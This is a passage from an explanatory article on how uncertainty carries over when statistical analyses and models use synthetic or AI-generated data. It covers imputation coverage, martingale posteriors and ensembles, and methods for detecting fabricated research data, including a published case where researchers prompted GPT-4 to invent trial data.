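Therapy equals 1 for patients who received it and 0 for the rest. Expected therapy is the share of similar patients who received it. This restores the missing effect without retraining the generator.

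The team tested the method on 250 simulated datasets at each sample size. Coverage for average age came close to 95% at every size with both CTGAN and TVAE. Before the repair, CTGAN's error for average age had hardly shrunk as the data grew, and afterwards it shrank at the ordinary 1/√n rate. For the effect of therapy, coverage reached 95% with TVAE, but with CTGAN it improved and stayed below 95%. The team also used records from a large stroke trial to estimate how aspirin changed the risk of death. In 15 repetitions with 500 patients each, 7 of the intervals from unrepaired data missed the true difference, and all 15 from repaired data contained it.

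The extra precision comes from the real sample, because the data holder has built that sample's estimate into the synthetic records. The data holder must therefore know in advance which quantities the analyst wants to estimate, and make a separate adjustment for each.

*GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (Keret and Shojaie, 2025) avoids that requirement for a family of models that includes logistic regression. The data holder releases the synthetic records with a small table of totals from the real data, such as the sum of age times income over everyone. These totals are enough to calculate an ordinary linear regression exactly, but not a logistic one. The analyst then looks for the logistic regression that, across the synthetic records, best agrees with the linear regression from the real data. The method ignores the synthetic outcomes, which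 are the hardest part for a generator to get right.

Keret and Shojaie prove that the error of this estimate shrinks at the ordinary rate if the synthetic predictors preserve certain features of the real ones. The totals give acceptable privacy only when there are many more people than variables.

### Allowing for privacy noise

In differential privacy, a parameter called ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values mean more privacy and more noise. NAPSU-MQ, the generator that Räisä and colleagues built to allow for this noise, starts from counts, such as the number of people with each combination of education and income. It adds random noise to the counts and fits a Bayesian model in which

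variance of a noisy count = sampling variance + privacy variance

More noise makes the model's parameters more uncertain, so the synthetic datasets differ more from one another and the combining rules give a longer error bar.

In a test with 2,000 records of three yes-or-no variables, four existing private generators gave intervals that were too short when analysts treated their synthetic records as real. Privacy noise can't explain this, because it happened even at ε = 100, where there is almost no noise. A fifth generator, used with the combining rules, gave intervals that were mostly far too wide, while NAPSU-MQ's coverage was close to 95%. Without multiple imputation, NAPSU-MQ's intervals were also overconfident. Leaving the noise out of the model had the same effect under strong privacy, but made little difference once ε reached 1.

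NAPSU-MQ was also the only generator whose intervals had consistently accurate coverage on census data, measured against estimates from the real records. However, it took up to ten hours, while another generator took 15 seconds. It handles only variables with a fixed set of categories, and the chosen counts must include the relationship the analyst wants to study.

*Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* reports that many private generators produced far too many false positives when ε was 1 or less. Only one, based on a smoothed histogram, kept the false positive rate under control at every privacy level, and it needed a fairly large dataset, such as 20,000 records.

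### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records in many small steps, often produce data that look more like the original than data from older designs such as CTGAN and TVAE. In *Diffusion models for virtual populations and pharmacometric simulations*, the error in the variance of patients' characteristics was 10.5% with a diffusion model and 20.8% with TVAE. In the TVAE data, 0.14% of synthetic patients had liver disease, compared with 1.95% of real patients. The comparison was uneven, because the diffusion model had several added refinements that TVAE did not. *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (2026) reports that TabDDPM, a diffusion model, preserved the effects of treatments well.

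These results concern how closely the generated data resemble the real data, and a close resemblance doesn't guarantee valid intervals. If a generator's average age is off by half a year, that error is small compared with the standard error of 1.4 years from 50 real records, but more than three times the standard error of 0.14 years from 5,000 records. Decruyenaere and colleagues expected diffusion models and language models to have the same problem as CTGAN, since their developers also optimise them for one overall criterion, but they didn't test either.

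### Language models that fill in survey answers

Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, measured coverage for language models and for TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. For each of 140 opinion questions from 14 American surveys, they drew 500 respondents and deleted half the answers. The deletions were either completely at random or depended on respondents' political ideology or on the answer itself.

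Each method filled the gaps five times. The team then estimated how strongly the answer was related to political ideology, combined the five results with Rubin's rules, and checked whether the resulting interval contained the value calculated from all respondents with complete records. After comparing 84 ways of prompting, they chose to show the language model the most similar respondents and ask it for a probability for each possible answer. They drew the imputed answers from those probabilities.

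The standard statistical method in the comparison was predictive mean matching, which predicts a missing answer and then fills the gap with a real answer from a respondent with a similar prediction. The table gives coverage for nominal 95% intervals.

| Method | Deleted at random | Deletion depends on ideology | Deletion depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean matching | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
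| TabPFN-3 | 94.3% | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 84.3% | 78.2% | 84.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 63.6% | 59.6% | 68.2% |

With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b's typical error was about the same as predictive mean matching's, but its intervals were 16–27% narrower. Its coverage also varied by topic, falling to 76% on the worst of the 14 surveys, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell to 50%. Both models did worst on surveys about race and about gender and leadership. Predictive mean matching's coverage never fell below 86%.

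Repeated draws from one language model are not proper imputation, because the model's parameters stay the same for every dataset. The variation between draws depends only on the model's own probabilities, even if those are wrong.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) shows how far agreement between draws can mislead. Van Buuren asked GPT-4o-mini 400 reading-comprehension questions, ten times each, while removing more and more of the passage that contained the answer. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% without it, yet the most common answer still made up 52% of the draws on average. For 41 of the 400 questions, the model gave consistent but wrong answers once the passage was gone. In such cases, between-dataset variance would be close to zero, so Rubin's rules would barely widen the error bar. The sampling temperature of 0.7 contributed to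 the agreement, because a temperature below 1 favours the most likely answers. Entropy, a broader measure of variety among the answers, did rise as the passage disappeared.

In the survey study, however, improper draws may not have been the main problem. TabPFN-3's parameters were fixed too, and its coverage was close to 95% when the deletions were random. Holtdirk and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure 100 times for two questions with Qwen3-30B-A3B. One asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. With 100 examples and random deletions, coverage was only 19%. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a 95% interval should extend about 0.10 either side, and the model's intervals did. Coverage was low because the estimates were centered 0.14 below the true value, a bias that Rubin's rules can't detect. On the other question, about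 doctored videos, coverage was 96%.

Accuracy scores can hide error bars that are too short. In a preliminary test, error bars contained the true value 42% of the time when TabPFN-3 always filled in the likeliest answer, compared with 90% when answers were drawn according to their probabilities. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, found that Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled gaps in well-known public datasets more accurately than traditional methods. But their score measures closeness to the deleted values, so a method can do well by always giving its best guess, which makes error bars too short. The models had probably also seen much of this public data in training, and traditional methods did better on newly simulated datasets.

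### Overconfident analysts and overconfident models

In these coverage studies, the overconfident intervals are the ones analysts calculate. The researchers did not train a student on the synthetic data and compare its stated probabilities with real outcomes, which could give very different results. In the earlier example, the generator's average age was typically 2 years off, and 95% intervals for the population's average covered the truth 11–15% of the time. If a student trained on the same records instead forecast the next person's age, its 95% range would extend about 20 years either side of a center that is typically 2 years off. If ages follow a normal distribution, that range would contain the person's age about 94.5% of the time.

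A student trained on data from a badly biased generator is not necessarily overconfident. If a student learned from CTGAN's simulated patients that age hardly affects the risk of death, it would predict similar risks for old and young patients. Its discrimination would be poor, but it would still be well calibrated if those risks matched the overall death rate.

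## Which uncertainty passes from a generator to the model trained on it

An analyst who adds 900 invented respondents to a survey gets the standard error wrong by putting the wrong sample size into the formula. Training a neural network adjusts the probabilities it outputs without calculating a standard error. Whether the statisticians' warning applies to a student model therefore depends on which parts of the generator's uncertainty those probabilities can express.

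### Chance and lack of data

A forecaster can be unsure about a coin flip for two reasons. Even if the coin is fair, earlier flips don't help predict the next one. Statisticians call this chance variation aleatoric uncertainty. An unfamiliar coin may also be biased, and more flips would reveal the bias. This second kind is epistemic uncertainty, which Simeone and Romano (2025) define in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* as the part that more relevant data or a better model can reduce.

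A single probability doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. A forecast of 50% suits a coin that has landed heads about half the time in a million flips, and also a coin that nobody has flipped. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as one reason it is hard to tell how much a generative model knows.

### What training copies

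Language models and most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For each example, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Suppose a generator answers yes to a question with probability q, and the student gives yes a probability of p. The student's average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. A student with enough examples and enough capacity therefore copies the generator's probability, whether or not it is calibrated. If the generator says yes 90% of the time and the right figure is 70%, the student learns 90%. Going from 1,000 examples to a million reduces the typical copying error from about 1 percentage point to 0.03, but doesn't push the student's confidence past the generator's. In self-training, the model's own probabilities already minimise the average penalty, so on average its own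 samples pull it in no direction.

In the simplest case, therefore, premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because the student's stated probability settles at the generator's as the student counts more examples.

There are at least two exceptions. First, developers often sample from a generator at a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 0.7, an answer to which the generator assigns 80% probability makes up 88% of its output, and the model trained on that output learns to assign it 88%.

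The other exception concerns facts that come up only once in the training data. Suppose a generator assigns 80% to one of two possible dates for each of 1,000 events, and that date is right for 800 of them, so the generator is calibrated. It then writes one document about each event, sampling the date. About 680 documents will give the right date (80% of the 800, plus 20% of the other 200). A student that memorises the documents will assign almost 100% to the date in each one, but only about 68% of those dates will be right. With 100 documents per event, the favoured date would appear in about 80, and the student could learn the 80%. The student trained on one document per event is overconfident because it saw too few draws from the generator, which is nearly the opposite of the fault in the survey.

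### Three heads in three flips

A generator's calibration depends on how it handles gaps in its data. Suppose a large collection of coins contains every possible bias in equal numbers. Someone picks a coin, flips it three times, and gets heads each time.

One generator uses the observed frequency, 3/3, and outputs heads every time. Its student sees nothing but heads and becomes certain of heads. Another generator averages over all the biases the coin might have, starting from a uniform prior, which treats every bias as equally likely before the first flip. It outputs heads with probability

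(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.80

Among all the coins in the collection whose first three flips are heads, the next flip is heads 80% of the time. So the second generator is calibrated, and the first is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Each student makes the same forecast as its generator.

The second student still loses the generator's uncertainty about the coin's bias. After three heads, the generator's best estimate of the bias is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the student counts 1,000 synthetic flips as evidence, it arrives at the same estimate with a standard error of only √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 0.013. The variance of the next flip is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both. For the generator, 0.133 of this comes from chance and 0.027 from not knowing the bias, but the student attributes all of it to chance.

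This makes no difference to a forecast of one flip, but it matters for longer sequences and for learning from new evidence:

| Forecast | From the three real flips | Counting 1,000 synthetic flips as real |
|---|---|---|
| The next flip is heads | 80% | 80% |
| The next ten flips are all tails | 1 in 1,001 | About 1 in 8 million |
| The next flip is heads, after ten real tails | 27% | 79% |

A neural network trained on these flips would do no better. The generator drew each flip independently with the same 80% probability of heads, so the network would learn that earlier flips don't help predict later ones. It would keep forecasting 80% no matter how many tails it saw.

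Johnson and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from missing information. They train the model on pairs of independent real responses to the same input, and show it one response while it predicts the other. If the model's forecast for a coin already matches the coin's true bias, seeing one flip should not change its forecast for the other. If its only information is that the first three flips were heads, its forecast of heads should rise from 80% to 83% after another head and fall to 67% after a tail. The covariance between the two predicted flips, which measures how much they vary together, is then 0.027, equal to the part of the variance that comes from not knowing the bias. The method outperformed existing techniques on ambiguous images, an artificial language task and navigation with a partial view.

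The pairs of outcomes have to come from the real world. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on only one outcome per input can estimate its total uncertainty but can't divide it into chance and ignorance. Pairs from the 80% generator would be misleading because its flips are independent. Their covariance is zero, so a student trained on them would appear to have nothing left to learn about the coin.

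### An urn that updates on its own draws

So far, the generator has kept its probability of heads fixed at 80%. A generator can also update after each of its own outputs, as if it had observed them. A Pólya urn works this way. It starts with four balls marked heads and one marked tails, which represent the uniform prior (one ball of each kind) and the three flips (three more heads). At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same kind.

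The first draw is heads with probability 4/5. After a head the probability rises to 5/6, and after a tail it falls to 4/6. On average it doesn't move:

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.80

The urn's share of heads is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Early draws shift the share noticeably, but later ones hardly move it, so it settles at a value that differs from run to run. About 6% of runs end with a share below one half, and about 19% end above 95%.

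Someone who watches a single run and counts every draw as evidence will end up certain of a value that the run reached by luck. The original uncertainty survives only in the differences between runs:

| Draws added | Average remaining variance within a run | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0267 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 |
| 45 | 0.0027 | 0.0240 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0265 |

The total variance stays at 0.0267 throughout. The variance between runs corresponds to the between-dataset variance in Rubin's rules. Proper imputation produces the same spread by drawing a new plausible bias for each dataset. Under the fixed 80% generator, the share of heads in separate datasets of 1,000 flips would have a standard deviation of only about 0.013, and nobody could recover the missing 0.16 from those datasets.

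When a developer trains one student on one synthetic dataset, the student can't learn a spread that exists only across datasets, even if the generator handled its uncertainty properly. Merging the datasets doesn't help, because the merged data just contain about 80% heads.

### Martingale posteriors

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn the urn into a general method. They argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, since anyone with data on a whole population would know its average exactly. Their procedure generates the missing part:

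1. Choose a rule that predicts the next record from the records so far.
2. Draw a record from the prediction, add it to the data as if it were real, and update the rule.
3. Continue until the estimate of interest stops moving.
4. Go back to the real data and repeat the whole process many times.

The distribution of the final estimates is the martingale posterior. In one example, Fong and colleagues began with ten values from a normal distribution with a true mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Their Bayesian estimate of the mean was 1.84, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Each run added 1,000 generated values and converged to its own mean, and the spread of these means closely matched the 0.30. An analyst who took one run and counted all its values as observations would report a standard deviation of about 0.03 for the estimated mean.

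Step 2 deliberately counts generated records as observations, as in premise 2 of the argument about synthetic data. This produces overconfidence when someone takes a single run and ignores the others, but it doesn't have to.

Fong and colleagues require that resampling add no new information or bias, so that it should "merely return uncertainty". A prediction rule that doesn't drift, called a martingale, satisfies this requirement. According to *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025), the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior if the rule treats the order of the records as irrelevant. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) describes later extensions of the method to time series and other cases.

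Repeated runs can recover only the uncertainty that the prediction rule expresses. The simplest rule, the Bayesian bootstrap, fills the urn with only the observed records. After three heads, the urn contains only heads, so every run gives heads a probability of 1. Likewise, the rule gives zero probability to any value missing from the sample.

Language models don't reliably obey the martingale condition. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models a dataset in the prompt and examined their predictions for further data points. In three experiments, the models' predictions violated the martingale property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning would require. A language model that keeps adding its own output to its prompt may therefore drift in a particular direction, and the spread between its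 runs may be too wide or too narrow. For repeated training, rather than data in a prompt, Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, uses a convergence theorem for martingales to show that the outcome depends on whether an outside source, even a minor one, contributes samples.

### Ensembles over several synthetic datasets

Researchers can keep the spread by training several students. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023) introduces one such method, the Deep Generative Ensemble. The method trains a generator several times on the same real data, each time from a different random starting point, and produces one synthetic dataset from each trained generator. It then trains one student per dataset and averages the students' predictions.

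The table gives the students' average AUROC, which measures how well they ranked real cases. The generator was CTGAN, and the six datasets included census, cancer and Covid-19 records.

| Training data | Students | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 1 | 0.889 |
| One synthetic dataset | 20 | 0.897 |
| 20 synthetic datasets merged into one | 1 | 0.912 |
| 5 separate synthetic datasets | 5 | 0.920 |
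| 20 separate synthetic datasets | 20 | 0.929 |
| The real data | 1 | 0.927 |

Averaging the predictions of twenty models trained on the same synthetic dataset works little better than using one of them, because they all learn the same generator's mistakes. Models trained on data from different generators make different mistakes, which partly cancel in the average.

AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. When van Breugel and colleagues kept only the predictions above a given confidence level, the ensemble was right more often than students of a single dataset. This suggests that the ensemble was less overconfident, but they didn't measure overconfidence by comparing average confidence with accuracy. They also plotted how much the students disagreed. Students of one dataset and students of the merged data both agreed closely among themselves, even where their decision boundary was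 in the wrong place. They therefore advise publishers to keep synthetic datasets separate and label them.

Testing a student on held-out data from its own generator also overestimates its performance on real data. Across five datasets, students scored an average of 0.841 on held-out synthetic data but only 0.738 on real data. On one artificial dataset, the scores were 0.819 and 0.508. A student copies its generator's errors, and a test set from the same generator includes those errors as correct answers. Testing each student on the other generators' data gave an average of 0.724, slightly below the average on real data.

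Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, work out how much extra datasets can help. For m datasets, the mean squared error of the averaged prediction is

error = (student variance + generator variance) / m + real-data variance + bias² + noise

Student variance comes from which records a generator happened to draw, and generator variance comes from differences between the fitted generators. Only these two terms shrink with more datasets. Two datasets give half of the possible benefit, and ten give 90%. The formula also applies to the Brier score, the mean squared error of predicted probabilities.

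The formula can predict the error with more datasets from the errors with one and two. In a test on American census data, with Synthpop as the generator, a decision tree had an error of 1.25 with one dataset and 0.96 with two. Doubling the difference gives a maximum possible gain of 0.58, so 32 datasets should reduce the error to 1.25 − 0.58 × 31/32, or 0.69, which is what Räisä and Honkela measured. Decision trees change a great deal when their training data change. Ridge regression, which changes much less, improved only from 0.78 to 0.77.

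Extra synthetic datasets help only if they differ from one another. On Californian house prices, a student that copies the most similar training record had an error of 0.165 with one dataset generated by Synthpop and 0.080 with ten. When a diffusion model generated the data, the error was 0.137 with one, two and five datasets and 0.134 with ten. Such an unstable student should improve quickly as differing datasets are added, so the diffusion model's first few datasets were probably almost identical.

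The real-data variance, which is how much the prediction would change with a different real sample, matters most for the argument about overconfidence. Generating more synthetic datasets doesn't reduce it, and retraining CTGAN from a new starting point on the same records doesn't reveal it. In the coin example, a generator that copies the observed frequency outputs only heads from any starting point, so twenty students trained on its output would all predict only heads. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble only crudely approximates the full uncertainty about the generator. Fitting the generator to a different resample of the real records for each dataset would capture more of that uncertainty. It wouldn't help in the coin example, because every resample of three heads is also three heads.

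### Repeated answers from a language model

Training a large language model twenty times is rarely affordable, so researchers often sample one model repeatedly instead. Van Buuren treats GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions about shortened passages as imputations of the missing text. The entropy of the answers should therefore rise as more text is removed.

The model met this standard only in part. Without the passage, it gave varied answers to 175 of the 400 questions. For another 95, its answers were correct with the full passage and completely consistent without it. It knew the answer anyway in 54 of these cases, and the other 41 were the consistent errors described earlier. For example, when asked what AFC stands for without a passage about American football, the model kept answering Asian Football Confederation instead of American Football Conference.

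Entropy predicted accuracy slightly better than the share of the most common answer did. With half the passage available, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy between questions, compared with 19% for the share. Entropy counts two wordings of the same answer as different answers, so it can overstate how much the answers vary.

Like repeated flips from the fixed 80% generator, these samples mix chance and ignorance. This matters less when a question has one right answer, because any spread in the answers must then come from ignorance or the randomness of sampling. A student trained on many samples per question could learn to be uncertain about the 175 questions. On the 41, it would learn to be confident in a wrong answer, and more samples would reinforce that confidence. These are predictions, because Van Buuren did not train a student.

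### Information that the student lacks

So far, the generator has been trained on only a few real flips. If it had learned the 80% from 1,000 real flips, a student could estimate the coin's bias from 1,000 synthetic flips with a standard error of about 0.018 (√2 × 0.013 ≈ 0.018, using the correction for a single dataset). The synthetic flips could be identical in both cases, so we can't determine from them alone how much certainty they justify.

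Premise 1 allows for outside checks. Li and colleagues add that a fixed teacher can serve as one, just as a proof checker can, if it carries information about the task and doesn't change along with the model. Random sampling can't serve as a check because it produces varied candidates but gives no information about which are right.

It can be hard to tell from within a training loop whether it contains an outside check. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that inferred its own criteria for good responses and then trained on its own earlier verdicts, with no outside information. It became stricter with each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses stayed the same. Noise in a judge's verdicts tends to average out over many examples, whereas a consistent bias accumulates.

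A deeper objection is that a model can learn something from computation even if no outside information enters. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a short learning algorithm, without any human games. In standard information theory, a deterministic calculation can't increase information, which would mean that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues trace this paradox to an assumption of unlimited computing power. An observer with unlimited power could derive every consequence of the rules at once, so the games would teach it nothing new. A real model has limited computing power, so it can learn useful patterns from games that another system has already computed.

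Finzi and colleagues call the learnable structure epiplexity. Roughly, it is the size of the model in the shortest description of the data that a learner with limited computing power could use. A quick estimate is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. Random noise has little epiplexity because the loss never falls, and simple repetitive text has little because the loss falls at once. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

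Their argument shows that premise 1 is not true of everything a model can learn. Chess strategy follows from the rules of chess and theorems follow from axioms, so a student that trains on checked proofs can justifiably become more confident about mathematics. But a generator can't work out the bias of a coin, the share of voters who support a policy, or the side effects of a drug by calculation alone. Premise 1 still holds for such facts, unless the generator has access to relevant observations that the student lacks.

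### Inputs that the generator never produces

Even a generator with accurate labels may cover only part of the world. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) study a two-class classifier trained only on synthetic inputs. They assume the labels follow the same rule as in reality, so the generator can go wrong only in which inputs it produces. They distinguish cases by how much of the real distribution the synthetic one covers.

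If every kind of real input appears often enough in the synthetic data, the classifier improves with more data at essentially the same rate as it would on real data, apart from a constant factor. That factor depends on how much rarer each kind of input is in the synthetic data than in reality. If one kind is ten times rarer, mistakes on it count ten times as much in the real world as they did in training.

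If some real inputs lie outside the synthetic distribution, training doesn't constrain how a sufficiently flexible classifier labels them. The classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and wrong on every uncovered input, even with infinite synthetic data. This can happen even when the two distributions closely resemble each other, because synthetic inputs can be extremely near the real ones without ever coinciding with them.

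A guarantee is possible again if both the classifier and the true rule change only gradually from one input to the next. If the classifier labels a synthetic example correctly, it then also labels inputs in a neighbourhood around that example correctly. The neighbourhood is larger when both the classifier and the true rule are far from a tie between labels, and smaller when either can change quickly. The extra error on real data is at most the probability that a real input falls outside all these neighbourhoods.

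To test the worst case, Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 real photographs of bears and big cats, had a model caption them, and gave the captions to four recent image generators to produce 32,200 synthetic counterparts. A neural network could tell the real images from the synthetic ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two distributions barely overlap. The team then trained classifiers on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. One classifier misclassified at most 0.5% of synthetic images but 99.25% of real ones.

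Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce that classifier. When the team trained 90 network designs on synthetic images alone, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. For the best of the four generators, one error rate accounted for 92% of the variation in the other. The synthetic data can't explain this success, so it must come from how neural networks tend to generalise, which the theory doesn't cover.

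Other experiments with simple artificial shapes show how unstable that tendency can be. The researchers gradually moved the synthetic inputs away from the real ones and across the boundary between the classes. At one point in this shift, the best training runs still reached the highest possible accuracy, while the worst did no better than chance. A developer who tested a single trained model on synthetic data couldn't tell whether it came from a good run or a bad one.

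Odunlami and colleagues measured errors, not confidence, but the theory has the same gap for confidence. The training penalty depends only on probabilities for inputs in the data, so the theory doesn't predict whether a student will be 99% sure or 50% sure about a kind of input it has never seen. In the experiments by van Breugel and colleagues, students trained on a single synthetic dataset were too confident in regions with few real records, even on the boundary between two classes. Students trained on separate datasets disagreed most in those regions, so their averaged predictions were less confident there.

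## What the detection of fabricated data says about generated data

The corrections for synthetic data work only if the analyst knows which records a generator produced. Investigators of scientific fraud lack that knowledge, because people who invent data hide that they did so. The investigators look for regularities that real measurements rarely have, such as numbers that vary too little. If a generator's output has the same regularities, a student model trained on it will learn to expect more regularity than the real world has, and may be too sure of its predictions.

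### A fit that is too good

The chi-square statistic measures how far a set of counts lies from what a theory predicts. It is the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. When the theory is right, the statistic averages its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of counts that are free to vary. A very large value is evidence against the theory, but a very small one is a reason to doubt the data, because real counts usually stray further from their expected values by chance.

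Suppose a student reports ten runs of 100 coin tosses, with 47, 53, 52, 50, 48, 51, 53, 49, 47 and 52 heads. No single run looks odd, but together they are unusually close to 50. The number of heads in 100 tosses typically differs from 50 by about 5, and these differ by about 2. The chi-square is 2.0 on 10 degrees of freedom, and real tosses would give a value that low in about one of every 270 sets of ten runs.

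In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher applied this reasoning to Gregor Mendel's pea-breeding experiments. Across all the experiments, the chi-square was about 42 on 84 degrees of freedom. Honestly recorded counts would fit the expected ratios that closely about 7 times in 100,000. Fisher suspected an assistant who knew which results Mendel expected.

Some of Mendel's counts also matched a mistaken expectation. Mendel classed a plant as pure-breeding if ten of its offspring all showed the dominant trait. A hybrid passes that test by chance with probability (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%, so among 600 plants Mendel should have counted about 222 as pure-breeding. Mendel overlooked this, expected 200, and reported 201. The shortfall is less than two standard errors, so it proves little alone. A generator's output can go wrong in the same way, because it reflects the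 generator's model of the data, including any errors in that model.

We can't tell from a suspiciously good fit alone what caused it. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (Pires and Branco, 2010) shows that Mendel's counts would look much as they do if he had repeated some disappointing experiments and reported the better result.

### Standard deviations and baseline tables

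Standard deviations vary from sample to sample too. For groups of n people from a normal distribution, a reported standard deviation typically differs from the true one by a fraction of about 1/√(2(n − 1)). With 15 people per group and a true value of 10, that is a difference of 1.9. If a paper reports 9.8, 10.1, 10.0 and 10.2 for four such groups, the values are too alike, because real samples would agree this closely only about once in 1,000 times.

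In *Just Post It* (2013), the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn used simulations to make this argument about two psychologists' work. He looked for the pattern in several papers by each psychologist and compared them with similar studies by other people. Raw data from one study gave a further clue. Real people favour multiples of five when they state how much they would pay for a product, but the participants in this dataset did not. Both psychologists resigned in 2012, after Simonsohn raised these concerns privately.

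The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a related test for randomised clinical trials. Trial reports usually include a table comparing the groups' age, weight and other characteristics before treatment. Patients are assigned to groups at random, so the p-values for these differences should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean that the groups match better than random assignment would usually produce, and too many near 0 mean that they match worse.

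In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 trials. For 43 trials that no journal had retracted, the probability of the baseline table was below 1 in 10¹⁵. Many of the results the test flagged had innocent causes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* checked 11 of its trials and found simple explanations for ten, such as standard errors printed under the heading "standard deviation". The eleventh was PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its investigators discovered that one site had assigned whole clinics to the same diet instead of randomising individuals. They had not invented any data, but they retracted the paper and published a new analysis.

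Mascha, Vetter and Pittet (2017) point out in *An Appraisal of the Carlisle-Stouffer-Fisher Method* that the test assumes the characteristics in a table are independent. Suppose a trial reports five measures of body size that rise and fall together, and by chance the groups match so closely that the probability is 2% for each measure. The probability for the whole table is also about 2%, but combining the five as if they were independent gives about 2 in a million. Rounding and skewed data also distort the p-values. Some researchers deliberately balance the groups in their trials, which makes genuine groups look too similar.

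Reviewers detect fabricated data more often when they have individual records than when they have only summaries. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2021) judged that 44% of submitted trials with patient-level records contained false data, compared with 2% of trials with only summaries. Carlisle often requested records because a trial already looked suspicious, which explains some of the gap.

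In most of these cases the averages looked plausible. Someone who invents data usually has an average in mind and can easily match it. Inventing the right amount of chance variation is harder, and so is reproducing odd values, rounding habits and the relationships between a dozen columns.

### Patients invented by language models

In 2023, the eye surgeons Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare asked GPT-4, with its data analysis tool, to fabricate data for a trial of two cornea operations, and told it which operation should have better results. Within minutes it produced data for a few hundred invented patients that favoured that operation, although a real trial had found similar outcomes for both. The surgeons published the exercise as a warning in *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research*.

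The journal *Nature* then asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester to screen the data for authenticity. They found that the recorded sex of many patients did not match their names, and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Vision before the operation had no correlation with vision afterwards, which almost never happens in real patients. GPT-4 had made the same mistakes as a human fabricator, producing averages that supported the intended conclusion without the relationships between columns found in real data.

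Newer models reproduce averages better. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models the averages, standard deviations and ranges of data from 1,000 hip-fracture patients in Japan. The models received no patient records or correlations, and each invented 1,000 patients in a single attempt.

| | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
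|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the real averages, in standard deviations | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Correlation between amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between days to surgery and days to first rehabilitation | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Anyone applying Fisher's reasoning would immediately spot Gemini's dataset as fabricated. The averages of two separate samples of 1,000 real patients would typically differ by about 0.036 standard deviations. Claude's averages are about as close as real sampling would make them, while Gemini's are more than 30 times closer than that. Gemini also matched the numbers of men and women exactly. The match isn't a fault, because the prompt had asked for these figures, but a real second sample would not match this closely.

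GPT-5.6 Sol made patients too alike in one respect, their daily functioning on admission. Its scores had a standard deviation of 11.7, although the prompt gave the real figure of 26.6. All three models got some relationships between variables badly wrong. For example, patients who stayed longer received more rehabilitation in the real data, but length of stay and amount of rehabilitation were almost unrelated in Claude's data.

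Wrong relationships in generated data can also mislead anyone who trains a predictor on it. A regression trained on Claude's dataset explained 63% of the variation in patients' functioning at discharge when Momosaki and colleagues tested it on other invented patients, but on real patients it did worse than predicting the average for everybody. A regression trained on real data explained 26%. Each model generated only one dataset, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

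### Survey respondents who are too alike

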